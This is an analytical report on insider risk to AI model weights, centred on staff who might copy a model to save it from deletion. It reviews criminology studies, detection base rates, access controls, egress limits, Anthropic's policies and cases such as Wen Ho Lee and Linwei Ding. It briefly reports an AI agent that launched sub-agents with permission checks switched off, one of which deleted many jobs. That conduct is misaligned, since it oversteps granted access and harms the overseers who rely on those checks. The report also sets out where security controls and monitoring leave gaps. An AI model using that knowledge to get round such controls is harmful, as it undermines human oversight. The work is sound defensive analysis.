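A well-meaning insider could use all three of these justifications for keeping one drive of copied weights, saying that nobody will steal it from a locked drawer, that the company was going to delete the model, and that the public will need it one day. Any of these may be correct. Neutralisation concerns how a belief helps someone justify an act, so an engineer's comforting excuse may still be true. But it does suggest that a sincere manner is weak evidence of a protective motive, because someone who has talked himself into a theft will also sound sincere.

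Concern for the employer can lead to rule-breaking as well. *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell, 2010) reports two surveys that asked working people about acts such as hiding damaging information to help the organisation. People who identified strongly with their employer were more willing to do such things if they also believed strongly in returning favours. The most devoted employees may therefore need as much attention as the resentful ones, at least when they think the company is about to harm itself.

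Most everyday violations have a more mundane reason. In *Understanding Nonmalicious Security Violations in the Workplace*, Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2011) surveyed computer users about breaking rules deliberately but without meaning harm. Users' intentions to break a rule depended on whether it would help them do their job, how risky it seemed, whether their workgroup accepted it and whether it fit their self-image. Expected punishment again had no significant effect. All three projects relied on self-reports, and none involved anything as serious as copying a company's most valuable files.

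### What research on real insiders adds

CERT, a security research programme at Carnegie Mellon University, has studied people who took their employers' data. In *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, Moore, Cappelli and colleagues (2011) analysed 48 cases and found two main patterns. An "ambitious leader" recruits other people and takes material for a larger plan, such as starting a rival business. An "entitled independent" usually acts alone and takes work they helped create, often because they feel it belongs to them.

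Many of these people took files within about a month of resigning, and CERT advises employers to check what a departing employee copied in the 30 days before and after giving notice. This check is useful for catching someone who wants to take a model to a rival. It would be less useful for catching a protector, who has no reason to resign and may act when the company announces that it will delete a model. Both could feel that the model belongs to them, though. An engineer who spent a year training a model may feel entitled to keep it and describe that feeling as a duty to protect it.

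Shaw and Sellers (2015), in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, describe how a person can move towards a harmful act. Some people start with a vulnerability, such as a history of breaking rules or poor judgement. They then come under strain, perhaps from debt, divorce or a lost promotion, and begin to behave in ways that worry colleagues. The employer may make matters worse by ignoring the behaviour or reacting clumsily. Childs's dispute with his managers fits the pattern fairly well. But many people divorce or quarrel with a manager, and hardly any of them steal secrets, so the model is better for deciding who needs help than for identifying thieves.

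An engineer with no suspicious income could still be planning to give a model to a foreign government, so making no money is not enough to clear someone. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) covers 173 Americans who spied against their country between 1947 and 2007, drawn from cases compiled by PERSEREC, a US defence research centre that studies the trustworthiness of staff. About 80% of those who began spying after 1990 received no payment, and divided loyalties had become a more common motive than money.

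### Signs that could separate a protector from a thief

Investigators cannot observe a motive, but they can compare what a person did with what a protector would have needed to do. Five signs seem the most useful, and neither Lee nor Childs does well on them.

| Sign | Wen Ho Lee | Terry Childs |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a colleague | Borrowed a colleague's tape drive but did not say that the files were classified | Refused openly, but only after managers asked for the passwords |
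| Amount taken | Much more than his own work required | Sole control of the whole network |
| Storage | An open network and portable tapes | Kept the passwords to himself |
| Timing | Said he began after losing files in 1993, but made another tape in 1997 | Refused as he was losing his position |
| Conduct when questioned | Denials, then admissions in stages | False passwords, then the real ones |

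Telling someone in advance is the best of these signs, because a thief who does it will probably get caught. Suppose that one in five people who claim a protective motive is telling the truth. Suppose also that 30% of real protectors tell a responsible colleague before they copy anything, but only 2% of thieves do. The chance that someone who told a colleague is a real protector is then:

(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 0.79

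If the person who copied the weights told nobody, the chance that their motive was protective falls only from 20% to about 15%, because most people with a protective motive also keep quiet. These invented numbers illustrate why investigators should give a lot of credit for disclosure but draw only a weak conclusion from silence. Telling a colleague should earn that credit only if the colleague could have stopped the copying.

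The amount taken was important evidence against Lee, but it would say less about the motive of someone who copied a single model, because even a person trying to protect the model would need all of its weights. Investigators could ask what else the person took. Someone who wants to save an old model from deletion does not need the company's newest one, or research notes that would help a rival train its own.

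The way someone stores a copy shows how seriously they took protecting the files. A protector has strong reasons to encrypt the copy and keep it offline, so Lee's use of an open network is strong evidence of poor judgement. It is weaker evidence of dishonesty, because a spy would not want strangers to find the files either. Secure storage is equally weak evidence of honesty, because a thief would also protect a valuable file.

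The timing of a copy is informative about motive only if investigators can check what the person knew. A copy made the day after the company announces a deletion fits a protective motive better than one made the day after a job offer from a rival. Lee's lost files could explain the tapes from 1993 and 1994, but they are a weaker explanation for the 1997 tape, which contained more recent weapons data. Reno and Freeh said Lee had looked for jobs overseas while he was making the earlier tapes, but the FBI agent admitted overstating some of the evidence for this.

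Conduct under questioning is the easiest sign of motive to misread. Lee's lawyers first denied that he had copied any classified data onto tapes, and he made admissions later, as the evidence mounted. Thieves behave like this, but so do frightened people who face dismissal or prison. FBI agents reminded Lee that the United States had executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for espionage, a remark Freeh later conceded was inappropriate. Such threats make the sign nearly worthless, because they give an innocent person a good reason to hide things.

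An employer would learn more by giving people a limited time to hand over a copy without losing their jobs. Someone who took a copy to protect the model, and who trusts the offer, has little reason to refuse once the company has a reliable archive. Some thieves would accept the offer too, and might keep a second copy.

### How motives change once the copy exists

Even if investigators could prove that an engineer was sincere when copying the weights, the copy would still be on the drive years later, when the engineer might have lost a promotion or joined a competitor. In CERT's cases, entitled independents often needed no more motive than a new job and the feeling that the work was already theirs. An engineer who developed a grievance would already have the weights, and so would have fewer chances to reconsider than someone who had to plan a theft from the beginning.

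An engineer who moves to a new employer may not intend to give the model away, but could be tempted to use it in small ways, such as looking something up in it or running it once to settle an argument about how it behaves. The new company might then be using a competitor's secrets without knowing it, and the engineer would have another reason to keep quiet about the copy.

Other people's motives matter as well, because anyone who discovers the copy, such as a former partner or a foreign intelligence officer, can threaten to report it. The keeper cannot ask the company for help without confessing. A blackmailer would normally have to pressure an employee into stealing something, but here the employee has already copied the weights. People can stay silent about such approaches for years, even without a private copy to hide. Lee first admitted in December 1998 that Chinese weapons scientists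 had sought classified information from him ten years earlier.

### Why the known cases are a poor sample

Almost everything known about insiders comes from people who got caught. Thieves may be easier to catch than insiders with a protective motive, because thieves have to contact a buyer or use the files.

Suppose that 100 protectors and 100 thieves copy something, and that employers catch 5 of the protectors and 40 of the thieves. If all the protectors and half the thieves of those caught say they were making a backup, only 5 of the 25 people who say so will be telling the truth. This is the one-in-five figure used earlier, even though half of all the copiers meant well. An experienced investigator could honestly conclude that the excuse is nearly always false, while an engineer who knows several careful keepers could honestly conclude that it is usually true.

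Court records also don't always establish motive. Lee, like Pho, pleaded guilty to an offence that did not depend on motive, so he never had to tell the court why he had kept the tape. Surveys aren't limited to people who were caught, but respondents have to predict their own behaviour, usually in much less serious situations. Neither kind of evidence can show what proportion of people who copy secret files act from a protective motive. A company that finds a private copy therefore has to secure the weights before it knows whether to believe the person who took them.

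## Whether access controls can bind trusted staff

Access controls can limit what staff are able to copy, even when a company cannot tell a well-meaning insider from a thief. But some staff must train, repair and run the model, and controls strict enough to stop them from ever copying the weights might also stop them from doing their jobs.

### What each control prevents and what it costs researchers

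The most direct control is to give fewer people access. In the earlier example of 200 people who each have a 1% chance of making a private copy, there is an 87% chance of at least one copy. With 20 people, the chance falls to 18%. The other 180 then have to wait for permission or ask a colleague to run part of their experiment. If the waits get too long, people find ways round them, as did the new employee who used colleagues' logins for about four months.

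Access controls also need to cover automated accounts, since whoever controls the program behind one can use its access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive, begun in April 2026, that reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, some researchers left model training for a time, and product teams paused most new features. These changes supported the whole drive, not just the access reductions. The post does not give the number of accounts that still have access.

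Central storage keeps the weights on a few guarded systems, so that forgotten checkpoints do not sit in project folders. Researchers can no longer keep a checkpoint next to their experiment, and everyone depends on the company's backups. A company that sells access around the world also cannot fully centralise its weights, because its released models have to run in many data centres.

Time-limited access expires when the task is over. Suppose 50 researchers each need the weights on 10 days a year. Standing access exposes the weights for 50 × 365 = 18,250 person-days a year, and temporary access for 500. The reduction helps most against an outsider who steals an employee's login, because on most days that login cannot open the weights. It helps less against an employee who wants a copy and can wait until next month, when they will have a legitimate reason for access.

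Under two-person approval, nobody can open the weights alone. In the version Anthropic described in May 2025, an employee who needs the weights uses a physical security key, gives a reason and waits for a colleague to approve the request. The permission then expires automatically. This process delays the employee and interrupts the colleague.

The approver also has to pay attention, which is difficult when nearly every request is innocent. Anthropic employees who use the company's coding tool are usually prompted to check unfamiliar commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says these checks appear weak, probably because employees so rarely find anything malicious that they have become less careful.

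When someone wants to copy a model to protect it, an approver who agrees with them is a bigger worry than one who isn't paying attention. If one colleague in 100 would knowingly help to save a model, an approver picked at random will almost always refuse. That share might rise to one in five in the week after the company announces a deletion, and a friend of the requester may be more willing still. The company can reduce this risk by having the access system, rather than the requester, choose the approver, preferably from a team with no attachment to the model.

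RAND points out that most uses of a model do not require free access to read its full weights, so a company can offer copy-resistant interfaces, programs that let staff run or test the model without direct access to the weights. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff heavily use an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. A company can allow such use without giving all of those employees the weights.

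An interface also limits the damage from unauthorised access. In April 2026, contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use several models, including Mythos Preview. The model was reachable for about two weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody got the weights. This account comes from rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's second such report.

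An interface that withholds direct access to the weights most restricts the researchers who study a model's internal workings. They need to read and change numbers inside the model, but they can only use operations the interface's builders have already added. A researcher with a new idea must either wait or ask for an exception. In 2024 Anthropic planned "robust, user-friendly tooling without direct access to model weights". Usability matters because researchers who find the tools too limited will ask for the weights instead.

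Ordinary encryption does not protect a model while it is running. Confidential computing narrows this gap by keeping data encrypted in memory and decrypting it only inside a protected part of the chip, so an administrator who can log in to the server cannot simply read the weights. It requires suitable hardware, slows the model somewhat, and makes debugging harder because engineers cannot look inside the protected area either. It does not protect against the people who decide which programs may run there, because an approved program must be able to read the weights.

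*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important areas for progress in AI security and tamper-proof hardware for holding weights eighth. The paper discloses that some of its contributors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company listed a study of using confidential computing throughout model development as a candidate project in February 2026, but started two other projects in April.

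### How an egress limit buys time

An egress limit does not depend on who is moving the data or why. Suppose a company lets 10 gigabytes (GB) a day leave the systems that hold a two-terabyte model. Moving all the weights through that connection would take:

2,000 GB ÷ 10 GB per day = 200 days

Rounding the weights to four bits would cut this to 50 days. Meta's LLaMA, at 130 GB, would have taken only 13 days, so the method protects large models much better than small ones.

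The limit is useful because it gives monitors more chances to notice. If they have a 2% chance per day of spotting an improper transfer, and the days are independent, the chance of catching it before it finishes is:

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98

The chance of detecting a 50-day transfer is 64% if the days are independent, but they probably aren't. A transfer that looks routine on the first day may look just as routine on the hundredth, in which case the extra time makes detection only slightly more likely. The company needs somebody to ask regularly why each large flow of data exists.

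An egress limit especially hinders someone trying to save a model from deletion, because they have a deadline. If the company gives 30 days' notice, at most 300 GB of the model's two terabytes, or 15%, can leave in time. A copy that incomplete is useless, so the employee would do better to spend the month asking for an authorised backup.

Researchers who mostly send out text may barely notice a limit of 10 GB a day, which is nearly two billion English words. A service with a million customers could reach that limit by sending each of them 2,000 words. The company therefore needs different limits for research and customer systems, and an approved exception for moving weights to a backup site or a new data centre. People can also carry data out of a building on storage devices, so the company needs physical controls on those as well.

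Anthropic called its own egress limits "preliminary" in May 2025. It expected to lower them eventually to the point where stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken into much of its network. Setting limits also forced the company to find out where its data was going, which was an unexpected benefit. By August 2026 it had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so any new outbound connection must be approved first.

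An air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside, is stricter still. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run models in isolated environments soon. Anthropic's public roadmap gives these updates but does not report the slowdown the company measured. That figure would be valuable to other companies, because nobody can judge whether isolation is worthwhile without knowing how much it slows research.

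### RAND's five levels and the insiders they address

RAND groups such controls into five security levels, each designed to resist a stronger attacker than the last. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals looking for an easy target. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should withstand the standard operations of leading state cyber agencies, and level 5 should withstand their highest-priority operations.

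At RAND's first two security levels, the main concern is outsiders. Reducing the risk from employees becomes a key goal at level 3, where RAND also places copy-resistant interfaces. At levels 4 and 5, the company has to expect that a foreign government might bribe or threaten a member of staff, so it cannot rely on any one person's loyalty. A well-meaning researcher who would never take a bribe falls under level 3, but a level 5 attacker could target a copy the researcher keeps at home.

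Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend this framework to algorithmic insights, the know-how that makes AI systems better, and identify 44 ways to steal them. Storage controls protect these insights much less well than they protect model weights. An employee can pass one on in a short conversation, and a few lines of code fit easily within an egress limit of 10 GB a day.

The main proposed safeguard is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge their work requires. Of the five proposed security levels, the first two mostly extend ordinary business security. The third adds formal classification of secrets and controls on insider risk. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might take years and need government support.

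An engineer who wants to save a model usually needs only the weights, not the rest of the company's know-how, so these measures are mainly aimed at other threats. But they could affect protective motives indirectly, because researchers who know only their own part of a project are less able to notice that something is wrong with the whole or to check a rumour that executives are hiding a danger. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to decide which insights are worth protecting this way.

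### Which insiders Anthropic left out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, is a voluntary commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Its ASL-3 standard aims to protect a model's weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and the company's own employees.

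A footnote then narrows the promise about employees. It commits the company to "robust controls to mitigate basic insider risk" but puts sophisticated insiders out of scope. The definitions separate the two groups only by access, not by skill, despite what the names suggest. A basic insider has neither standing nor temporary access to systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated insider has standing access or can request temporary access.

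An accountant who is a brilliant hacker counts as a basic insider, while a researcher who works with the weights every day counts as a sophisticated insider even with no knowledge of security. An engineer who might copy a model to save it from deletion is most likely to be among the sophisticated insiders, the excluded group, because the people who build and study a model are the most attached to it and the most likely to have access.

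According to Anthropic, which called the change minor, the previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The wording changed little, but the standard no longer covered anyone who could copy the weights with their normal permissions, which is a large change if the concern is private copies.

The employees excluded from the standard are still subject to two-person approval when they need the weights and to egress limits when they move data. The exclusion means the company did not promise that these controls would be enough. That is more honest than claiming a protection it could not provide, but employees and the public should not read ASL-3 as a guarantee against the researchers with the most access. The similar numbering is also confusing, because insiders are a main concern of RAND's level 3.

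### The argument over who counts as an insider

In November 2025 the researcher Oliver Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic was probably breaking this commitment. The standard covers theft by corporate espionage teams, and Anthropic runs Claude in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of those three companies ordered a team to take the weights, its members could get physical access to the machines, and that it is extremely hard to protect a computer's memory from someone with unlimited physical access.

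Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, answered instead that the May 2025 footnote put the scenario outside the policy. On this reading, people at a cloud provider with access to the relevant systems are insiders too. Karnofsky supported this with a US government definition of insider threats, and doubted that executives at those companies would approve such a theft.

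Habryka thought almost nobody would read "insider" so broadly, and estimated that the broad meaning covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, not the 50 to 100 a reader might expect. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic probably had more insiders than the partner companies did, and that thousands of partner employees did not have authorised access to weights. But the footnote refers to access to systems that process weights, and Habryka argued that data centre staff can have this access without permission to open the weights themselves.

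Habryka has the stronger argument about wording. A company that uses "insider" to include another company's executives ought to say so, and Karnofsky promised to push for a clearer policy. It is harder to settle whether anyone broke the commitment, because Clinton could not discuss the arrangements made with specific partners. Habryka guessed that there was about a 6% chance that one of the three providers would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year.

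The dispute makes no difference for a researcher employed by Anthropic, because both sides agree that staff with access to the weights are insiders, whom the policy excludes. But the broad reading increases the number of people who could make a private copy without being covered by the promise, including some who would work for companies whose rules Anthropic does not write.

### Anthropic's position in 2026

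Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the detailed list of controls ASL-3 had required, which it now considered too rigid, but the exclusion of sophisticated insiders remained. The February risk report states that defending against them would need more security investment than the company had made so far, and it keeps the same access-based definition.

Besides two-person approval and egress limits, the ten controls the report lists include blocking unapproved software on staff devices, preventing staff from saving weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter, and making people with privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour. Several of these work very well against stolen passwords, but most of the ten are designed to let through an employee who is doing an approved task on an approved device in an approved place.

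According to rud.is, the August report still puts sophisticated insiders out of scope and adds that no frontier AI developer currently meets the higher standard of protecting against them. It lists the same kinds of controls but redacts the caveats on six of the ten. The redactions may keep useful information from thieves, but they also prevent outsiders from telling which controls have serious gaps. Anthropic expects the problem to get harder, partly because closing other ways to misuse its models makes stealing the weights more attractive.

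The August report also describes an accident that shows how a person's access can spread to software. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks it was trying to delete only its own jobs, and has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the permission bypass. A researcher with access to the weights may now have dozens of such agents working at once, so rules written for one person have to cover those agents too.

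### What outsiders ask of the industry

Published safety frameworks are a weak guide to how well companies control their own staff. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

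These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may have stricter controls than it publishes. They also cover much more than security, so a low score does not mean that staff can take the weights. But outsiders have to rely on such documents to judge whether a company can stop its own engineers from taking them. Stelling and colleagues found that many of the commitments were too vague to check and that some had weakened over time without a clear explanation.

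Two laws now give the frameworks some force. One of them, California's SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework, and a company that breaks its own can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies an incentive to leave their most trusted staff out of their frameworks, because a company that promises to control those staff risks a fine if it fails.

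In the European Union, developers of the most powerful models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. The code sets criteria for what their frameworks must contain. Its security measures are more specific about staff and include background checks on people who have, or could reasonably get, access to unreleased weights.

### What vetting can and cannot find

Gekker and colleagues also propose that governments and companies work together on vetting tailored to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities, though they do not include this among their ten most important priorities. Governments have information that employers lack, such as whether a foreign intelligence service has been in contact with an applicant. Vetting can also reveal false qualifications or a record of stealing from previous employers.

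Vetting is much less suited to finding a well-meaning insider. A criminal record check won't reveal that someone is fond of a language model. The person may have no debts or foreign contacts, and the company may have hired them for their strong views about safety. Nghia Pho and Harold Martin both repeatedly took secrets home during their years in American intelligence, where vetting is among the most thorough anywhere.

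False alarms are also a serious problem because so few people would ever make a copy. Suppose that 2 out of 200 employees would do so, and that a check flags half of these people and 5% of everyone else. It then flags about 11 employees, of whom only one would have made a copy:

(2 × 0.5) ÷ (2 × 0.5 + 198 × 0.05) ≈ 0.09

The other would-be copier passes the check. If one employee in 1,000 would make a copy, about 99% of those flagged would be innocent. A company that removed everyone flagged would lose many good researchers to stop one copy, and some of them might have reported a real danger.

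Checks are likely to flag innocent people from some groups more than others. Those that count foreign relatives, travel or birthplace against an employee fall mostly on immigrants, and AI companies employ many of them. Suspicion of this kind can also damage an investigation, as it did in Wen Ho Lee's case. Questions about mental health or debt can also discriminate, and they discourage people from asking for help when they most need it.

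To vet staff fairly, the company would look at behaviour relevant to the job, ask everyone with the same access the same questions, and let people see and challenge its decisions. If someone is flagged, the company should talk to them before removing their access. It could also ask researchers what they would do if it decided to delete a model they cared about. Some would lie, but the company might learn from an honest answer that its staff don't know how to request a backup.

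### Who controls the administrators

Every control in this section has an administrator who can change it. Administrators set the egress limit, decide who may approve requests and maintain the system that records them. An administrator with a protective motive could make a copy more easily than the researchers the controls are meant to restrain. Terry Childs had this kind of control over San Francisco's network.

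The usual remedy is to divide an administrator's job among several people. The person who sets the egress limit should not also be able to erase the record of changing it, and someone who administers the approval system should need another person's approval to use the weights. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to the code that runs its security systems. It also requires digital signatures that identify who made each change, and makes named teams responsible for the most critical parts of the code. These measures slow urgent repairs, so a company also needs an emergency procedure, followed by a review of everything the administrator did.

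Executives are harder to restrain because they can replace the people who are supposed to check them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that, once AI can do the work of a company's research staff or double the pace of progress, developers be able to show that even malicious employees with the greatest access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. According to the policy, this will probably mean restricting everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own. Anthropic's plan for that stage relies more on keeping complete records, using AI to look for worrying behaviour by insiders, and having outsiders review its reports.

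The company judged in August that it had not reached that threshold, but with less confidence than before. It thinks AI could plausibly automate research on that scale as soon as early 2027. The recommendation also concerns misuse of powerful models in general. An executive who wants a private copy of one old model would be a smaller problem, but the same controls would have to stop that executive.

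Independent checks can find faults that insiders no longer notice or would rather not report. Outside auditors of Anthropic's first ASL-3 design suggested important improvements, and the company listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining work. Auditors should examine such exceptions because a rule that covers 95% of access may not cover the administrators who have the other 5%.

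An auditor who checks a sample can learn whether a control usually works, but will probably miss a single private copy. Checking one in ten permissions to open the weights gives only a 10% chance of seeing the one that led to a copy. It would be better to check every transfer of a complete set of weights, since these should be rare, and to sample the routine requests.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of its shareholders, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators with more access to internal information than outsiders normally get. An embedded evaluator could ask to see last month's changes to the egress limit and compare them with the administrators' explanations. But the evaluator would be another person with privileged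 access, so the company would need to let them inspect the controls without giving them the weights.

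## Whether monitoring can find a private copy

Some staff need to open a model's weights to do their jobs, so access controls let them. If one of them makes a private copy, the company will only find out if it notices the copying or hears about it later. In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, says insider theft is hard to catch "short of having a camera that is always watching employees". Weights are large, which should make them easier to monitor than most secrets, but well-meaning insiders are harder to spot than most thieves.

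### What a company can observe

Since the original stays in place, the company has to look for traces of the copying itself.

Access records show which account opened a checkpoint, when, and from which machine. They are most useful if every legitimate use has a recorded purpose, such as a training run or a safety test, because a reviewer can then look for uses without one. A researcher who has a real task and also wants a private copy will still look normal in these records. The volume of data leaving the system is then a better clue, because limits on the rate of outbound data mean a full set of weights can only leave slowly.

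John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, told Axios that AI developers should start by listing their proprietary data and who has access to it. For weights, the list would include every approved copy, where it is and who is responsible for it. If the company then scans its storage and finds a checkpoint that is not on the list, the checkpoint is either a mistake or a private copy. Without a list, the company can't easily tell a private copy from the many files that somebody presumably needed. With or without a list, the scan covers only the company's storage, so it would miss a copy on a drive in someone's home.

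Monitoring software can also compare people's activity with their own past activity or with that of colleagues in similar jobs. This works best for routine work, and AI research is not routine. It may work worst when someone is most likely to make a protective copy, such as in the week after a company announces that it will delete a model. Many researchers may then open the old checkpoints for a last experiment, so anyone making a private copy would be hard to pick out.

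Colleagues may notice what software misses, because people who are upset about a deletion often talk about it. Suppose, as before, that 30% of protectors tell a responsible colleague. With three protectors, the chance that at least one does so is 66%. If half of those colleagues tell the company, the chance that it hears of at least one copy is about 39%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a company should care a great deal about whether its staff are willing to talk to it.

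The usual warning signs of an insider threat are little help in spotting a well-meaning insider. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence about insider threats into means, motive and opportunity. Under motive, it recommends that companies report on vetting, security violations and the results of their insider-risk programmes. A well-meaning insider can have a clean record on all of these, with no grievance and no unexplained money. That leaves evidence about opportunity, meaning who can reach the weights and what they do with them.

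Their definition of weight exfiltration also involves someone who would "make and distribute" an unauthorised copy. Someone who keeps a copy on a drive in a drawer has not distributed it, so a company that watches mainly for distribution will miss it.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose that a company has 3,000 staff, three of whom have made private copies. Its monitoring system flags 90% of copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The expected number of people flagged is:

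3 × 0.9 + 2,997 × 0.01 = 2.7 + 29.97 ≈ 33

Fewer than three of the 33 flagged people are copiers, so each has only about an 8% chance of being one. The chance is this low because innocent people outnumber copiers a thousand to one, even though the system is far more accurate than most real ones.

The company can do much better by watching only people with access to the weights. If 200 people have access, including all three copiers, the system flags between four and five people, more than half of whom are copiers.

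| Who the company watches | Copiers in the group | Copiers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 staff | 3 | 2.7 | 30 | 8% |
| 200 people with access | 3 | 2.7 | 2 | 58% |
| 50 people with access | 3 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 85% |
| 200 people, with one copier outside the group | 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 48% |

The last row shows the risk of narrowing the group. If the access list leaves out an administrator or an old automated account, for example, the company has no chance of catching the person it left out, so it needs to make sure the list is accurate before relying on a short one.

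The number of people wrongly flagged at a 1% false-alarm rate also depends on how often the system makes a fresh judgement. If it checks the 200 people once a month, and its errors are independent from one check to the next, it will wrongly flag about 22 of them at least once in a year. If it checks every working day, that number rises to about 181. A vendor that advertises a 1% false-alarm rate should therefore be asked whether the 1% applies to each check or to each person over a stated period.

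The 90% detection rate is also optimistic for this kind of insider. If the system was trained on cases of theft and catches only 30% of protectors, it will find about one of the three copiers among the 200 people, and a flagged person will have only a 31% chance of being a copier. The company should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to check a file transfer, not as proof that the person made a copy.

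### Detectors trained on invented employees

Most published research on insider detection can't establish the true rates, because companies rarely release logs of staff activity and have few confirmed insiders to label in them. Researchers often use a synthetic dataset from CERT, the Carnegie Mellon programme that studied insider theft. It simulates the logins, emails, web visits and file copying of an imaginary company's staff and adds a few scripted insiders. Some of these insiders take data to a competitor and one type is a disgruntled administrator, but none keeps a file to protect it.

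The proportion of insiders varies between editions of the test data, which affects how accurate a detector looks. One widely used edition has 70 insiders among 1,000 staff. If a detector caught 90% of insiders and wrongly flagged 1% of other staff, about 87% of the people it flagged in that edition would be insiders. In a later edition, with five insiders among 4,000 staff, the figure would be about 10%. Someone choosing detection software for an AI company should ask which edition its maker used.

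*Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection* (Tuor et al., 2017) used the harder edition. It trained neural networks to learn normal activity and rank departures from it. With the best model, the insiders' activity had an average anomaly score at about the 95.5th percentile. That would save analysts a lot of work, but in a company of 3,000 people, about 134 colleagues would have higher anomaly scores on the same day than someone at that percentile.

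Language models can read messages and documents, not just count events, so they might detect something about motive. *Scalable and Ethical Insider Threat Detection* (Gelman and Hastings, 2025) tested whether language models could find signs of insider threats in reviews that employees post on job sites. The models' scores agreed with human experts' scores in most cases, but the models did worse on reviews written by people than on synthetic ones. The test measured agreement about hostile sentiment, not whether the reviewers later acted on it. A model trained to detect resentment would be unlikely to flag an engineer who loves the company's products and can't bear to see one deleted.

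### Nineteen months of uploads at Google

Linwei Ding's case is the best-documented example of an AI company failing to notice an insider, though he was not a protector. He joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, began uploading two thousand pages to his personal account in about May 2022. The pages described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train and run large models. While uploading them, he was first discussing a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founding another.

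Google did not discover these uploads until late December 2023, about 19 months after they began. According to the March 2024 indictment, Google first became suspicious in early December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. He told a company investigator that he wanted them as evidence of his own work. After he resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Its staff only then searched his older network activity and found the first uploads.

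Google had the evidence in its own records, but nobody had looked at them. Los Alamos was in a similar position after it flagged Wen Ho Lee's copying in 1993. If Google had kept its records for only a year, it would have lost those covering roughly the first seven months of uploads by the time anyone checked.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stand, though Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

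Chhabria's ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet it lasted almost a year at one of the world's largest technology companies and stayed hidden for months afterwards, which gives little confidence in monitoring.

There are two reasons not to apply the 19 months directly to weights. Even at a megabyte each, two thousand pages come to 2 gigabytes, a thousandth of the size of the trillion-parameter model used as an example earlier, so a system that measured data volume could easily miss the pages and still catch the model. On the other hand, Ding exposed himself by uploading again and by looking for investors, which someone who copies a model once and puts the drive away does not do.

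### The recording device at OpenAI

The alleged bugging of an OpenAI conference room was discovered much faster. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. On 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a room that executives used. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier.

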